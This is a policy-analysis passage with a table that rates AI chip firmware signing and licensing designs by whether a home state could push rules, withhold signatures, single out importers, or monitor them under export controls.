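The table rates each design by whether the home state could use one of the four powers against an importer. Where a design has several approvers, the importer is taken to be one of them. "Exposed" means the home state could use the power alone, through the firmware or licence system. "Protected" means it could not, even with two other approvers on its side. "Doubtful" covers everything in between. "Withhold" covers only stopping or crippling chips by refusing a signature, since a vendor can stop writing security fixes under any of these designs. The judgements assume that the importer would find a restriction hidden in an update.

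| Design | Push a rule | Withhold | Single out | Observe | Can owners keep obsolete rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor alone signs, voluntary updates (today) | Doubtful | Protected | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Vendor alone signs and issues licences | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Only until the licence expires |
| The same, with a baseline ruleset | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Only the baseline |
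| Vendor alone signs, updates expire, no device-specific rules | Exposed | Exposed | Doubtful | Exposed | Only until the update expires |
| All five sign, voluntary updates | Protected | Protected | Protected | Doubtful | Yes |
| All five sign, updates expire, five can extend | Doubtful | Exposed | Doubtful | Doubtful | Only if all five agree |
| All five sign, updates expire, three can extend | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | If three agree |
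| All five sign, updates expire, one can extend | Protected | Protected | Protected | Doubtful | If one agrees |
| All five sign, any one can issue a licence | Protected | Protected | Protected | Doubtful | If one agrees |

Under today's system, it is doubtful that anyone could push a rule to chips or single out particular ones, because operators can refuse an update. They might accept it, however, if it came with an urgent repair. The system could move to the second row without new hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that existing AI chips could support licences within a year through a firmware update, if they could verify firmware, prevent rollback and store data securely.

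With a baseline ruleset, all four entries are doubtful because the protection depends on how much the baseline allows. An importer that needs only small groups of chips could refuse a new rule or a demand for information and lose little, but one that is training a large model would have to accept the home state's terms or stop training.

If updates expire and device-specific rules are barred, the vendor could still stop everyone's chips by not renewing the updates. Barring device-specific rules probably would not prevent the vendor from singling out one country, because a rule could target a chip model or type of work found mostly there.

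If all five must sign an extension, the home state cannot write a new rule without the importer's signature. But it can threaten to let the firmware lapse unless the importer signs a new rule, even one that singles out the importer's chips. Both entries therefore depend on which side could better endure a shutdown.

If three parties can grant an extension, the home state needs two allies to make the same threat. The three could easily single out the importer if extensions could name particular chips, but if extensions had to cover all chips, they would have to shut down their own chips as well.

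It is doubtful that an importer could block observation under today's system or any design that requires all five signatures, because a vendor can monitor its customers without using firmware. An importer could veto a tracking rule in the firmware and still have to accept monitoring software, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, as a condition of its next purchase.
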